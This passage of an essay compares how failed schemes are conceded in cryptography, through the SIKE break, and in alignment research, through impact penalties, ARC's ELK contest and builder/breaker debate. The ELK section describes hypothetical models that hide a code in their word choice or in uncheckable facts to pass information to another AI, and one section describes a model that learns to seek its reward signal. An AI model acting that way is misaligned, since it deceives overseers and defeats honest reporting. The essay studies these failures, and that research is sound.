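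David Jao, who led the SIKE team, answered the forum post 14 minutes after it went up and called the result "legitimate, and very impressive". The attack seemed to need detailed knowledge of the starting curve, so he mentioned that users could generate a random curve instead. But he warned that attacks only get better and refused to claim that this change would work. Eleven days later, another cryptographer on the forum reported a two-page paper that claimed to break the altered version too.

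NIST did not plan to choose among the fourth-round candidates for another 18 to 24 months, according to FedScoop's *NIST post-quantum algorithm candidate’s future uncertain, with second attack proposed*, so the SIKE team had time to look for a repair, but it gave up in less than seven weeks. On 15 September, Jao, Azarderakhsh and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation* that SIKE and SIDH "are insecure and should not be used". Changing the starting curve had not stopped the attack. Two other proposed repairs avoided it, but each made performance and key size at least ten times worse.

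Outsiders found the flaw in SIKE, so a break can count without an author's help. The other four explanations all hold for SIKE, including the one about patches. Cryptographers measure speed and key size, so others could check the claim that a patched SIKE would be too slow or its keys too large. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure of what an impact penalty loses when it stops protecting vases.

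Much like Harms, or Soares and colleagues in 2015, the SIKE team gave up its scheme and defended the wider field. It pointed out that several other cryptosystems built on maps between curves don't use SIDH and are unaffected.

Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's project, said the break showed that public evaluation was working, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody*. It did stop NIST from standardising a broken method, but SIDH had been public for 11 years by then. The designers' website, SIKE's *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation*, lists 18 papers on its security, including one from 2019 called "How to not break SIDH". Chloe Martindale, who co-wrote that paper, helped break the altered version in 2022. If a scheme with fixed parameters, a cash prize and many expert attackers can last that long with a fatal flaw, a few years without a counterexample are weak evidence that an alignment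 scheme is sound when hardly anyone has attacked it.

### One consistent story is enough

In its work on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report honestly what it knows), ARC counts a proposal as broken if anyone can tell one consistent story in which it fails. Christiano's *My research methodology* describes alternating between thinking of an algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails.

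A story about how a scheme fails also has to hold up under scrutiny. One proposal was to search, with AI help, for models of the world that people can understand and that also predict the data. Christiano imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads its training data off the simulation, without ever working out how the atoms relate to anything people care about. He then noticed that this was impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. So he changed the story to a model that is merely lower-level than human concepts, and concluded that the proposal probably failed after all.

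ARC turned the rule into a contest in early 2022. It offered at least $5,000 for any training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had listed, so that breaking the strategy would require a new counterexample. It offered $50,000 for an especially promising idea that ARC hadn't considered, or one that could be broken only with a new idea. Once ARC posted a counterexample in the comments, later entries had to handle it too.

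ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that eight people shared $70,000 for proposals chosen from 30. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won $50,000.

ARC had counterexamples even to the proposals that won prizes, but they required stronger assumptions. One popular strategy was to reward a model for giving answers that help a second AI system with some task, in the hope that honest answers would be the most useful. The simple counterexample is a model that hides a code in its choice of words. Entrants whose proposals didn't address this got an honourable mention. Others restricted the wording or required the answers to be consistent. To break those versions, ARC had to imagine a model that hides its code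 in facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it gave those proposals full prizes.

The contest therefore valued a patch, very roughly, by how much more a breaker had to assume. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Christiano had already called the underlying problem "incredibly imprecise", since nobody has defined what makes a story plausible. The SIKE team didn't have to make that kind of judgment about a recovered key.

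Some researchers think the rule is too strict. A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* complained that it makes people keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter's example was an AI rewarded during training for approaching a diamond, which might learn to want either diamonds or the reward signal. A breaker points to the second possibility and concludes that simple reward training won't work. The commenter preferred to ask which training conditions lead to which result, and thought that experiments could already narrow this down.

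Abram Demski, who wrote the post, replied that a builder is free to make that argument. If people treat every counterexample as decisive and never return to the proposals they dropped, he suspected that they are applying the method badly. Christiano had answered a related complaint that his stories involve unrealistically simple AI systems. He doubted that a technique that fails for simple reasoning would work for complicated reasoning, because he had seen no scheme that relies on complexity to succeed. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and thought a clear example of why none exists would also be valuable.

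The commenter has a point about how people use the results. A story about an AI that pursues its reward signal shows that reward training isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail. Researchers who drop the approach because of the story alone are treating a possible failure as a likely one.

### Schemes too vague to break

Under either set of rules, a precise proposal is easier to break than a vague one. When Christiano couldn't think of a way for an algorithm to fail, he filled in more details, and failure stories became easier to find. ARC tried to stop entrants from using vagueness to avoid counterexamples. Entrants had to say exactly how to implement an idea, unless they submitted a broad idea along with a counterexample to the whole category.

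Harms's agenda included both an exact formula and a metaphor, his picture of a basin. A small example was enough to refute the formula, but no calculation could have refuted the metaphor, and the strategy that depends on it survives. Harms would have had less to retract if he had never written the formula, though readers would also have learned less.

Vagueness also lets people read the same result in opposite ways. People could disagree about how much sparse autoencoders' poor results mattered because nobody had said in advance how much of a model an autoencoder had to recover.

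### Patching as science, and as a way to hide failure

Demski makes a good case for patching in his post. He sees the exchange between builder and breaker as cooperative, and mostly as the ordinary method of philosophy. A critic who thinks a whole plan is hopeless should produce a counterexample that shows it. If the critic can offer only a fiddly technical objection, that is a good sign for the plan. Even when the plan is doomed, ruling out one version after another is still progress, though slow.

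The first counterexamples to impact penalties needed only a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt, but after a few patches Armstrong needed a second robot to construct one. The patches had removed the simple failures, and researchers could compare new versions on a set of small test worlds. The error in the first proof for prover-estimator debate was also no reason for Brown-Cohen and colleagues to abandon the scheme.

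But a series of patches can also change what a scheme is meant to do or how much it covers. Turner openly acknowledged that his penalty's purpose had changed, but someone who read only the 2020 formula would not have known that the original problem had come back. Later debate protocols kept their purpose but covered fewer questions.

A history of repairs can also support opposite conclusions about a scheme. Turner took four successful repairs as a reason to expect a fifth, but a critic could count the same repairs as four failures of the original idea. Without an agreed point at which to stop patching, the repairs could not settle the disagreement.

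ARC's contest guarded against moving targets by requiring each new entry to handle all the old counterexamples as well as the latest one. The version of attainable utility preservation with a stepwise baseline and rollouts would have met that standard, at least on the five gridworlds. Turner's 2020 formula would not, since an agent using it can break vases without penalty. By this standard, the earlier changes were ordinary scientific repairs, and the 2020 formula was a new scheme with the old name.

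SIKE's designers could have done the same. Jao had a tweak ready on the first evening, and a second version of SIKE with random starting curves would have looked like a normal response. He refrained from claiming it was safe, and other researchers broke it within two weeks.

### Failures nobody announced

Some schemes end without any statement. Impact penalties almost ended this way, because Krakovna and Turner gave their verdicts only in remarks after they had moved on. Without those remarks, the work would look unfinished rather than abandoned. An author who loses interest in a scheme gains little by writing up its faults, and may lose some reputation.

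The seven cases leave out broken schemes whose authors never publicly conceded. This distorts the comparison of the five explanations, especially the one about authors helping to break their own schemes. Suppose that researchers find fatal flaws in 100 schemes. Authors find ten of the flaws themselves and publicly admit nine. Outsiders find the other 90, but the authors publicly admit only nine of those. Half of the 18 recorded concessions would then involve an author who helped break the scheme, although authors found only a tenth of the flaws. This kind of selection could produce the pattern in the table even if an author's participation made no difference to whether a break was sound.

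The bias probably affects the other explanations too. Authors may find it easier to admit an exact algebraic mistake than to admit they have given up a vague hope, which would make precise claims look more likely to end in a concession than they are. An author with a patch ready can also publish it as an improvement without calling the old version broken.

This is less of a problem for ARC's contest, because its results don't depend on the entrants' candour. ARC published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the submissions. But the results cover only ideas that people were willing to submit when they expected someone to attack them.

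Cryptography also has a public record, but the SIKE team still worried that people would forget SIKE was broken. Jao and colleagues considered withdrawing from the competition, but instead submitted SIKE to the fourth round unchanged except for a postscript declaring it insecure, so that the warning would appear where an unsuspecting user was most likely to look. NIST's *Fourth Round Status Report* (2025) lists SIKE among the four candidates NIST studied. NIST chose HQC instead in March 2025, and its page for the round carries the SIKE team's warning beside the files. The team said it was lucky to be able to add the warning, since not every team with a broken submission can.
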